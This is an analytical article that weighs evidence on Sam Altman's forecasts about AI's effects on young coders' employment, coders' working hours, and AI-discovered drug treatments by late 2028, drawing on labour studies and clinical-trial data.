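Holding education constant halves the gap, and the rest could be chance. Jobs for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

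Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that some of the differences between occupations more and less exposed to AI began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they call the results descriptive patterns and say they can't yet tell how much AI contributed. Their lab now updates the main figures every month.

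### Junior and senior coders

Voss used the November 2025 version of the study to look at software developers alone. The number aged 22 to 25 had fallen 19% from its late-2022 peak, while every age group over 30 had grown, with developers aged 41 to 49 up 14%. The 19% matches the Stanford shortfall only by coincidence, because Voss measured the fall in the number of young developers and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a gap relative to other young workers.

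Voss estimates that total developer employment still grew by 4.4% after October 2022, because people aged 22 to 25 make up only about 8% of developers. A 19% loss in that group lowers the total by 1.5%, and growth of a little over 6% among all other developers more than offsets this. Even if the young group were twice as large, the total would still have grown by about 2%.

Voss thinks careful studies in the US and Denmark, and one by Anthropic, find no link between AI exposure and total employment because a slump among beginners can easily disappear in an average. This explanation fits the Danish study less well. That study used government payroll records and could rule out effects larger than about 1%, so it might have detected a loss like the American one unless gains among older workers offset it. Denmark may not have had the same slump.

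Voss reports that entry-level software postings are 28% below their 2022 peak. That doesn't show that employers cut back more on beginners, because software postings of all kinds on Indeed have fallen by roughly two-thirds from their own peak. Computer science graduates, however, have an unemployment rate of 6.1%, higher than that of liberal arts graduates.

In his September post, Seldo cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire. Entry-level hiring has fallen 65% since 2019 at big technology companies and 75% at early-stage startups, while engineers' share of hires has risen from 46% to 55%. That share can rise while the number of engineers hired falls. If a company cut its hiring from 100 people to 50, it would go from hiring 46 engineers to about 28.

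Age is also an imperfect measure of experience. A 35-year-old who leaves teaching for a first coding job counts as an older worker, so the age figures don't show whether career changers have trouble getting hired.

### Why hiring fell

The end of the 2021–22 boom explains when the slump began. A MongoDB employee, writing on emptysqua.re, recalls that big technology companies hired more engineers than they needed, partly to keep them from competitors. If overhiring led to the slump, openings should have fallen furthest in the field that grew most, and young developers' employment should have started falling before AI could do much of their work. Both happened, with Voss putting the peak in young developers' employment a couple of months before ChatGPT appeared.

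Voss argues that none of the explanations besides AI accounts for a slump among 22- to 25-year-olds while 40-year-olds thrive. A hiring freeze could produce this pattern, though. If a company neither hires nor dismisses anyone, its 40-year-olds stay and nobody replaces its 25-year-olds when they turn 26. But a freeze across the economy would also hurt young people in occupations less exposed to AI, where employment grew by 10%. The effects of overhiring should fade, yet the gap was still widening in mid-2026.

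Higher interest rates would hurt companies that depend on borrowing or investors, and they probably contributed to the first fall in hiring. That damage should ease after rates come down, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes the gap.

A US tax change may also have reduced demand for coders. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad. A startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on coders in the US could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite making no profit. The change should have hurt coders of all ages, especially at small companies, and the harm should have eased after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

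Job openings recovered in 2025, but they began rising in May, before the law passed. Software's share of openings also rose in other countries. The tax change can't easily explain why young people lost ground outside computer occupations, or why older developers did well.

If companies were sending the work abroad, coding jobs would fall in the US and rise elsewhere, and jobs that people can do remotely would fall most. Controlling for remote work reduces the Stanford gap only a little. India's outsourcing companies also face demands for steep price cuts, which would be odd if they were gaining a lot of American work. But companies can also hire coders abroad directly, and routine junior work is probably the easiest to move. Offshoring may account for more of the long decline in programmers, which began well before ChatGPT.

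AI should reduce hiring most where it can do a beginner's tasks, and the effect should grow as the tools improve and spread. The age pattern and the contrast between automated and assisted work fit this expectation, but the timing fits less well. Voss finds that young developers' employment fell fastest in 2024 and early 2025, and attributes this to coding agents. However, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced coders down in early 2025, and Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work after companies adopted agents.

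Tools with such small benefits could have displaced beginners if the tools were much better at simple tasks than at the work in METR's trial. Employers may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve, in which case some of the lost jobs could return if AI improves less than they expected.

The overall pattern suggests that overhiring and higher interest rates started the slump, and that AI is one reason young people in exposed occupations have missed the recovery. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, similarly attributes weak technology hiring partly to overstaffing after the pandemic and considers AI a more recent factor. The Stanford estimates are too uncertain to quantify AI's contribution.

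### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies blamed AI for only about 4.5% of the layoffs they announced in 2025, according to Voss. That share covers all occupations and relies on the reasons employers chose to give. A company that overhired can look efficient to investors by blaming AI for its layoffs. Another company may avoid mentioning AI because it fears a backlash from staff or customers.

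The Stanford researchers found that young workers were leaving AI-exposed jobs at a lower rate, whereas widespread layoffs caused by AI should have raised it. But they also cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college graduates in California.

Even an honest count of AI layoffs would miss most of what the Stanford study found, because a company that leaves entry-level positions empty because of AI has laid off nobody. Voss reports that Salesforce hired no engineers in its last fiscal year, which by itself would not appear in layoff figures.

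### Coders' pay

In July 2025 Altman said that programmers' salaries in Silicon Valley were rising extremely fast, but nationally they weren't. Developers' average pay rose 11.4%, from $132,930 in May 2022 to $148,100 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while pay for all workers rose 12.7%. Altman also predicted that coders would make three times as much money, which would take about 30 years if developers' pay kept rising at the same rate.

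Advertised software pay also grew modestly in the year to December 2025, by 2.1%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), though it describes the trend as upward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had adjusted to AI mainly by changing how many people they employed, with little change in base pay.

Altman may still have been right about Silicon Valley. Technology companies there often pay top engineers largely in shares and bonuses, which base pay leaves out, and a bidding war for a few thousand AI specialists would barely move an average across 1.7 million developers. Pay also varies by industry. The median developer at a software publisher earned $164,550 in May 2025, compared with $132,050 at companies that design computer systems for others.

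However, his claim is weak evidence of a general shortage of coders. If employers everywhere wanted far more coders than they could find, coders' pay should have risen faster than other workers' pay.

### Where future senior coders will come from

A modest cut in hiring can produce a fall like the one Voss found. Suppose a company hires 20 coders a year at age 22 and nobody leaves, so it has 80 coders aged 22 to 25. It then cuts hiring to 15 a year. After three years it has 65 coders in that age group, a fall of 19%. Its total number of coders has still grown, because it keeps hiring and the coders who turn 26 stay with the company.

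The smaller intake would eventually leave fewer experienced coders. If every company did the same, there would be a quarter fewer 32-year-old coders a decade later, unless people joined from other occupations or countries. Employers could raise senior pay at once, but they couldn't quickly produce people with ten years' experience.

Beginners' work used to cover part of the cost of training them. They wrote simple code, a senior coder corrected it, and they gradually learned to judge code for themselves. The MongoDB employee writes that many young hires left after a few years but had already done enough useful work to justify the investment. If an agent does that work for much less, the company bears the cost of training, and a competitor can hire the trained coder. Each company then has a reason to leave the training to others, even though they will all need senior coders later.

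IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring because it believes beginners with AI can do work that once required senior staff. It is redesigning their jobs around talking to customers and specifying what software should do. These beginners might learn judgment sooner than earlier ones did, because they would practice it from the start. But they might also approve faulty code because they never learned to recognize it.

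A shortage of senior coders is far from certain. Companies may need fewer of them than they have today if Voss is right that agents will take over reviewing, maintaining and releasing software within ten years. But if agents stop improving before then, the companies that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 will be competing in the mid-2030s for the people IBM and others trained.

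## Whether coders work more hours

A company that needs 10% more hours of coding can hire 10% more coders or have its current coders work 44 hours a week instead of 40. Altman's forecast that coders will be busier covers both cases. Job counts show only how many coders there are, so finding out how much each one works takes other evidence, such as time diaries and the timestamps on submitted code.

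### Altman's case for long hours

Altman said he doesn't expect AI to bring most people a four-hour working week, in an interview with Ti Morse, the host of Relentless, released on July 26, 2026. He said technology has long promised more leisure without delivering such a short week for most people. People always think of new things to want, he said, and they judge their lives by how others are doing, which he called "a relative game". According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026), he also thinks people want to create things and feel useful. With superintelligence, he expects everyone to be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be" and to complain about it while being secretly happy.

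With that wording, Altman compares people's future workload with the leisure they expected, which leaves open whether they will work more than they do today. He also told Morse that technology has given people more leisure than in any earlier period. So by his account technology has already shortened work, though the work week is still far longer than four hours. Coders' hours could fall from 40 a week to 32 without contradicting him.

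The "relative game" explains long hours better than it explains happiness. If two coders compete for one promotion and both go from 40 hours a week to 50, each has the same chance as before and ten fewer hours of free time. Both might prefer a rule that everyone leaves at five. People can also satisfy a wish to create without a job, for example by making songs with AI all day, but being busy in that way doesn't help a coder who needs a salary.

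Critics objected mainly to Altman presenting heavier workloads as a benefit. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, accused technology executives of changing their story. He wrote that they used to say AI would free people to do what they love, and now say it will let people do more work. TechSpot objected that Altman seems to assume everyone has a satisfying, creative career, when people with monotonous jobs would gladly work less for the same pay. That assumption fits coders better than most workers, since many of them program for fun, though enjoying a side project doesn't mean they enjoy working to an employer's deadline.

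Earlier in 2026, OpenAI encouraged companies to try four-day weeks without cutting pay. Some already have. TechSpot cites a study that combined such trials from around the world and found that revenue rose 8%, workers' fatigue fell 10% and their stress fell about 35%. The trials show that employers can shorten hours if they want to, but the results may not carry over to other companies, because those that volunteer probably expect a trial to go well.

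### How the working day changes

A coder's hours depend on how fast the coder works and how much output the employer expects. If AI makes a coder who works 40 hours a week 1.5 times as productive, the week stays at 40 hours when the employer expects 1.5 times as much software. It grows to about 53 hours when the employer expects twice as much, and shrinks to about 33 when the employer expects only 25% more.

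Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas business school at the University of California, Berkeley, watched expectations rise at one American technology company. They published their early findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Ye spent eight months of 2025 observing work at the 200-person company and attending meetings, and the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Laura Counts, who writes for the school, Ye described how AI made work more intense:

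- Employees took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues, or that nobody would have attempted.
- They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer real breaks.
- They kept several pieces of work going at once, some of them by running multiple agents.

Workers often took on the extra work without being asked. They enjoyed the momentum while prompting, but looking back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warned that the extra effort can then become the expected standard. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that some of the new work also fell to engineers at the company, who had to help co-workers whose AI-built software was incomplete.

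The study describes in detail how work expands, but it covers a single company, includes workers who aren't coders and has no comparison group without AI. It relied on observation and interviews, so it can't show how many hours AI added.

Ioannou (2026), in *AI Promised Less Work. I Have Never Worked More*, describes the same change from a coder's side. He used to handle two or three serious tasks a week, one at a time. He is now a vice president of technology and runs several agents in parallel, each of which eventually needs him to answer a question, approve a plan or read code. If five agents each need a decision every half hour, a coder is interrupted every six minutes on average. He also takes on work he wouldn't have thought worth starting two years ago.

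Willison (2026) has talked to people who lose sleep because they can't resist building another feature with "just one more prompt". Steve Yegge, a programmer who calls this effect the "AI vampire", told LeadDev that AI can keep people at their computers too long. He regrets helping to set unrealistic standards for the industry.

But AI can also make the work so tiring that people do fewer hours of it. Willison says that after an hour or two on parallel projects, his mental energy for the day is almost gone. He can stop because he works for himself, but an employee who is exhausted by 11 in the morning usually has to stay until the end of the day.

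### Who keeps the time saved

AI shortens some tasks, and at home, where no manager assigns more work, people keep the time they save. Researchers used browsing data from more than 200,000 American households to track how people used ChatGPT between 2021 and 2024 (Stanford University, 2026). They found that ChatGPT made users 76% to 176% more efficient at online chores such as job hunting and travel planning, and that users spent the time they gained on leisure, including social media, television and friends.

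At work, managers usually decide how to use the time AI saves. Meta's chief technology officer said employees should use the gains from AI to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb", according to a headline on TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026). Managers also have to keep up with competitors. Altman told Morse about a startup that had rebuilt a whole set of office software when it was about two weeks old. In 茄子's Chinese transcript, he says this would have taken a year not long ago. A company with such fast rivals will be reluctant to shorten its coders' workweek.

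*AI and the Extended Workday*, by Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), offers an economic explanation. Workers who can bargain for a share of the gains from AI may take some of that share as free time. Workers with few other employers to choose from get a smaller share and have less freedom to cut their hours. In highly competitive markets, much of the gain goes to customers as lower prices or better products, so employers have little to share. Jiang and colleagues found that hours had grown most where workers had few other employers to choose from and where markets were highly competitive.

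Experienced coders can probably bargain better than beginners, who have had a harder time getting hired. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) contrasts Willison, who chooses his own hours and projects, with a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company. The engineer described himself as "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because he passes his manager's instructions on to the AI, and he has little say in how many he passes on.

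### Measured hours

The most detailed measurements come from a company that had decided in advance to use the gains from AI to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 coders at a medium-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

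| Average per active coder | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests a month | 21 | 43 |
| Days a month with any activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days a month with any activity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The time between a coder's first and last recorded activity of the day also grew by about 40 minutes, from 4.7 hours. These figures probably overstate the change in working time. A coder who has always worked until six seems to work longer if the day's last code submission moves from five to 5:45. But the figures also don't count work that leaves no record, such as reading an agent's plan in bed. He and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the pull requests coders opened and the reviews they wrote, which agents don't do for them, and got much the same result.

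Active days rose by 8%, while pull requests per active day rose by nearly 80%. The researchers estimate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests that they link to AI, so most of that increase came from more pull requests per active day.

More output doesn't necessarily make a day harder. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and approving one may take less effort than writing one by hand. Coders had twice as many pull requests to review, and they kept up partly by checking less. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment.

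Multitudes, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams, studied more than 500 coders in 2025. The coders merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, told Scientific American that people had felt pressure to get more done and that this seemed to add to their hours, though the study doesn't prove that AI was the cause. If total commits grew as fast as pull requests, the share made outside normal hours fell slightly.

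A wider comparison of code repositories shows only a small difference. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits containing AI-written code came outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits. It found no consistent difference at weekends. The small gap may exist only because coders who like to work in the evening use AI more.

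Time diaries measure hours more directly. Jiang and colleagues used a government survey in which about 124,000 Americans accounted for one day in 15-minute intervals between 2004 and 2023. They compared occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 25th. After ChatGPT appeared, weekly hours in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 relative to the less exposed ones.

The increase is surprisingly large for the first year of a chatbot, and the researchers didn't observe who used AI. They measured exposure by comparing job descriptions with AI patents. Their main sample leaves out the technology sector, and the data end before coding agents spread. The result makes longer hours more plausible for office workers in general, but it can't show what happened to coders.

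### What coders say about their hours

Coders reported that AI saved them an average of 3.9 hours a week in early 2026, according to DX, which sells software for measuring coders' work. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 JetBrains survey in which nearly nine in ten coders said they saved at least one hour a week, and one in five said eight or more. People often misjudge such savings, as METR's first trial showed. If the 3.9-hour average is accurate, a coder who still works 40 hours a week gets about 11% more done. Neither survey shows that coders' working weeks became shorter.

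The longest hours reported here are at AI companies. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, TechSpot reports. An employee who left OpenAI in 2025 worked at least 70 hours most weeks and said the company never tried a four-day week during that time. These interviews show that access to the best coding agents doesn't guarantee short hours. But the companies are racing to release new models, so their staff might work just as long without the agents.

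Surveys about stress are even harder to convert into hours. Tech Equity, an Oakland advocacy group, surveyed 373 technology workers, some of them unemployed, and 78% said AI had increased stress at work, according to KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (2026). People with complaints may have been more likely to respond. In October, *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) also reported growing distrust about how AI may affect coders' jobs.

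Burnout can rise without any increase in workload. Bilić Arar (2026), in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, attributes it to coders losing their identity as builders when they become reviewers. Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, found a split that fits this explanation. About half of the technology workers they surveyed felt that AI had made them more capable and confident, while the other half felt less sure of their value.

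### Longer hours with fewer coders

Fear of losing their jobs can make people work longer hours. In the Tech Equity survey, 76% of those with jobs worried about AI's effect on their job security, and a worried coder is less likely to refuse extra work. After layoffs, the remaining employees may also take on the work of those who left. Long hours can therefore be a sign of weak demand for coders. If demand were strong, coders could more easily refuse the extra hours or charge more for them.

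Suppose a team of ten coders works 40 hours a week each, or 400 hours in total. The company dismisses three, and the other seven go up to 46 hours. Each remaining coder works 15% more, as Altman's forecast might suggest, but the team's total falls by about a fifth, to 322 hours. The company could get the same 322 hours by keeping all ten coders on a four-day week of about 32 hours, if it were willing to keep paying ten full salaries.

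## Whether AI could find a treatment for a major disease within two years

Altman's forecast about disease has a deadline, around October 2028, so it is easier to check than his forecast about coders, but it is unclear what would count as finding a treatment. Before he spoke to Berman, AI had already produced drug candidates for serious diseases, and there was early evidence that one of them helps patients. But a new drug that AI discovers after the interview has almost no chance of reaching pharmacies by the deadline, because trials alone usually take about a decade.

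### From an idea to a medicine

Researchers usually start with a target, often a protein that they think helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then make variants until one binds strongly, lasts long enough in the body and seems safe. That version becomes the drug candidate. After testing it in animals for harmful effects, the company asks a regulator for permission to try it in people.

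Trials in people have three phases, and most drugs fail in one of them. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives these averages for 2014 to 2023:

| Stage | What it tests | Share of drugs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit in patients | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Benefit and safety in more patients, usually against a placebo or an existing drug | 55% |
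| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 92% |

Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that a drug entering phase 1 is eventually approved:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

That is about one in 15. The usual benchmark had been 10.4%, from a 2014 study that Chancellor (2024) cites. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) divided large companies' approvals by the number of drugs they had put into phase 1 and got about 14%. The odds also depend on the disease. MedPath's *Biopharma Clinical Success Rates Drop to 6.7% Amid Evolving R&D Landscape* gives 4.5% for respiratory drugs, 4.7% for cancer drugs and 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders.

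Phase 2 eliminates the most drugs because it is usually the first real test of whether the target matters in patients. Lack of benefit accounts for 56% of failures in phases 2 and 3, and safety problems for 28%, according to the review *Pharmaceutical Drug Lifecycle* (2026). Companies also drop some effective drugs because a competitor's drug works better or would take too many of their sales.

The median time from first human trial to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. AI was spreading through the industry over the same period.

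### What AI can speed up

AI saves the most time before trials begin. It can search genetic data and published research for targets, propose molecules and predict which ones will bind. Dubach (2026) reports that a model from Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, solved 50% of the cases on the hardest test of predicting how molecules fit proteins, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3, an earlier model. Drug companies have signed deals with Isomorphic potentially worth more than $4 billion. They paid only $82.5 million upfront and will pay most of the rest only if the drugs succeed.

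The Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine specializes in AI-designed drugs. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its projects take 12 to 18 months on average to produce a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for traditional discovery. Its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project. The company chose what to count, and critics have objected to such timelines before. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research, notes that the famous timeline for an early project on the protein DDR1 left out the time spent developing the AI model.

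Even if AI could find a drug candidate instantly, most of the wait for a new medicine would remain. If discovery takes four years and trials take ten, cutting discovery to one year shortens the total from 14 years to 11, or by about a fifth. The same arithmetic applies to a coder who writes code ten times faster but spends most of the week on other work.

AI can also help with trials by searching medical records for suitable patients, choosing hospitals that are likely to recruit them and drafting documents for regulators. Enrolling patients took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). If AI halved that time in both phase 2 and phase 3, it would save about 16 months. Companies also lose time between trials, and those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according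 to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

The time spent observing patients is much harder to shorten. Suppose researchers give 320 people either a drug or a placebo for a year and compare how much lung capacity each group loses. If the drug's benefit builds up steadily, the difference between the groups after six months is half as large. The number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of that difference, so a six-month trial would need about four times as many people, or 1,280. Recruiting them could easily take longer than the six months saved, and the shorter trial would miss any harm that appears later in the year.

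### Rentosertib and the lungs

Insilico's rentosertib is the strongest example of an AI-designed drug with evidence in patients. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until breathing becomes difficult. About 5 million people have the disease, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's trial. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and approved drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it.

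AI helped with both main steps of the discovery. One Insilico system ranked targets and put TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, at the top of one list. Another generated molecules that block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

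The next trial, a phase 2a study, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 in patients on the placebo.

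The difference of about 119 milliliters would matter to patients if it lasted. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI drug research, puts the smallest meaningful change at around 80 milliliters. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few patients who did unusually well or badly could have moved the averages a lot. The researchers had also designed the trial mainly to test safety.

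Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, also looked promising for lung function after 12 weeks in a small trial, but it didn't help patients in two large phase 3 trials. Rentosertib acts on a different target, so it may do better. Still, McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, notes that several well-funded programs for this disease have failed.

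Insilico began a phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July 2026 and plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China. Patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks while doctors measure their yearly loss of lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received a dose in September.

The results may come too late for Altman's deadline, and approval would take longer still. If enrollment takes the industry average of 16.3 months from the first dose, the last patient will join in January 2028 and finish in January 2029. To have results by October 2028, the company would have to enroll everyone by about the summer of 2027. It may manage that, since the average includes trials for which patients are much harder to find.

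### Other drugs with a claim to AI

A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib is closer to approval. In a phase 3 trial, 35% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those taking Sotyktu, an approved drug that works in the same way. Zasocitinib's owner, Takeda, has trial data from nearly 3,000 patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

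Psoriasis is a major disease by number of patients, affecting an estimated 64 million people (Everson, 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). But it is rarely fatal, and patients already have effective drugs. Someone who hears "a treatment for a major disease" probably imagines something more like a drug for Alzheimer's.

It is also debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, traces the drug to work that began around 2016 at Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger. Their main tool calculated from physics how tightly each molecule would bind to a target that researchers already understood, a method most chemists would call simulation rather than AI. In LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Nimbus describes using physics-based design for years, along with machine learning.

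There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. Deane, a professor quoted in Human Progress' *How AI Uncovers New Ways to Tackle Difficult Diseases*, says people have been heavily involved in every supposedly AI-discovered drug so far. No drug that meets a strict definition had FDA approval as of February 2026, according to Dubach. Under a looser definition, zasocitinib could become the first to be approved within months of Altman's interview, about 11 years after the project started.

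Several other drugs are in trials. Generate:Biomedicines has been moving an AI-designed drug for severe asthma, GB-0895, into phase 3. IntuitionLabs reports that Iambic Therapeutics' cancer drug IAM1363 produced a response in 28% of patients with HER2 cancers who had already had many other treatments. A response means that tumors shrank, not necessarily that patients lived longer.

The failures are at least as informative, and IntuitionLabs lists three:

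- DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Its developers abandoned it two years later.
- BEN-2293, from the British company BenevolentAI, failed to show a benefit in 2023. The company laid off 180 people.
- SGR-2921, from Schrödinger, caused two deaths among patients in a trial. The company stopped work on it in August 2025.

All three passed computer tests and then failed in people, for different reasons. The two deaths show why regulators insist on small, slow early trials, which limit how many people a bad drug can hurt.

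Across the field, AI seems to help drugs get through phase 1 trials but not yet phase 2. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed phase 1 in the latest three-year period, a far higher rate than for comparable drugs. In phase 2, their pass rate was about the same as that of comparable drugs. Too few have finished phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and companies that use AI may differ in other ways, such as choosing targets that earlier research had already tested.

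If AI raised the phase 1 rate from 47% to 75% and changed nothing else, the chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would raise the chance of approval to 13.3%. To double that rate, AI would have to get better at predicting which targets matter in human disease, but most of the AI programs in Roland's data designed molecules for targets that people had already chosen.

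Altman needs only one drug to succeed, however. Insilico has eight other drugs in phase 1. At the average rates, each has a 13% chance of passing both phase 1 and phase 2, and the chance that at least one of the eight does is about 68%, if their outcomes are independent. Dozens of companies are making similar attempts, so AI will very probably produce more drugs with some evidence of benefit, though that evidence may not arrive by October 2028.

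### Old drugs for new diseases

Finding a new use for an existing drug is the fastest route to a treatment, because companies already know how to make the drug and doctors know its main risks. AI did this successfully six years before Altman's interview.

In a letter to The Lancet in February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for Covid-19. They had used AI to search a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases for an approved drug that might both keep the virus out of cells and calm inflammation. The FDA authorized emergency use of baricitinib with another drug later that year, and fully approved it for some hospitalized adults in May 2022, about 27 months after the letter.

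Two large trials found fewer deaths among patients given baricitinib. In a trial of 1,525 people in hospital, 8% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo, though the trial missed its main goal of stopping patients from getting worse. The difference was smaller in a British trial of more than 8,000 people, where 12% died with the drug and 14% without it.

Few diseases would allow the speed that Covid did. Hospitals were full of patients, so researchers could fill trials quickly, and doctors knew within a month who had survived. Regulators treated the drug as urgent. A repurposed drug for Alzheimer's would also start with existing safety data, but researchers would have to follow patients for a year or more to see whether their memory declined more slowly.

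BenevolentAI's results also depended heavily on whether it started with an existing drug. The old drug it suggested worked within months, while BEN-2293, a new drug it designed, failed. Other repurposing results are still far from reaching patients. Researchers used an AI model to screen existing compounds and found that halicin, once studied for diabetes, kills bacteria. Halicin is a promising antibiotic lead, but its main successes so far are in laboratory dishes and mice.

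### Can general-purpose models do this?

Most of these drugs came from specialized software, but Altman bases his hopes on general-purpose models like those that have solved difficult mathematics problems. If such models can find ideas that experts missed in one field, they might do the same in biology, where no one can read all the literature and papers in different specialties may be connected in useful ways.

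There is some support for this. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Gene editing changes a cell's DNA, so a new mechanism might let doctors correct faults that current tools can't reach. But the discovery is not itself a treatment. The first therapy using CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, was approved in late 2023, about 11 years after scientists showed they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA.

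Other AI executives have made more ambitious forecasts than Altman. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI to help cure most diseases in five to ten years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the big medical advances people are waiting for would come within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). Ramesh's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026) reports doubts that such predictions are realistic.

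A computer can reject a bad proof the same day, but Insilico needs 320 patients and a year to test one idea about lung disease. Better reasoning can't replace such experiments, because much of the information a model would need about the human body isn't in any data yet.

But this reply is weaker against Altman's actual forecast, which covers only finding a candidate, than against a promise of cures. Trial results also lag years behind the technology. The drugs that finished phase 2 by 2025 came from AI systems now several generations old, so their ordinary success rate is poor evidence about the models of 2026. A model that chose better targets might greatly improve the odds in phase 2, but the improvement wouldn't appear in trial statistics until around 2030.

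### What could happen by October 2028

Altman didn't define a potential treatment or a major disease. The table separates the stages of evidence he might have meant and covers projects that start after the interview.

| Stage of evidence | Had AI helped a drug reach it before the interview? | Could a new project reach it by October 2028? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug candidate, tested only in laboratories and animals | Yes, many times | Very likely |
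| First trial in people | Yes, DSP-1181 in 2020 | Possible, but tight |
| Existing drug that helps patients with another disease | Yes, baricitinib in 2020 | Possible if results come quickly |
| New drug with early evidence of benefit in patients | Yes, rentosertib in 2025 | Unlikely |
| Approval of a new drug | No, unless a loose definition of AI counts | Almost impossible |

Starting a first human trial within two years would be tight. At Insilico's usual pace, a project that began in October 2026 would have a drug candidate between October 2027 and April 2028. That leaves six to 12 months to make enough of the drug, finish the animal safety tests and get permission for a trial. A company could do it, but a single bad result in animals would push the trial past the deadline.

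Drugs already in trials have a much better chance. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, AI companies will be able to cite a newly approved drug for a common disease. The approval would do little to support Altman's forecast, though, because it depends on trials that ended before he spoke and on chemistry that predates ChatGPT.

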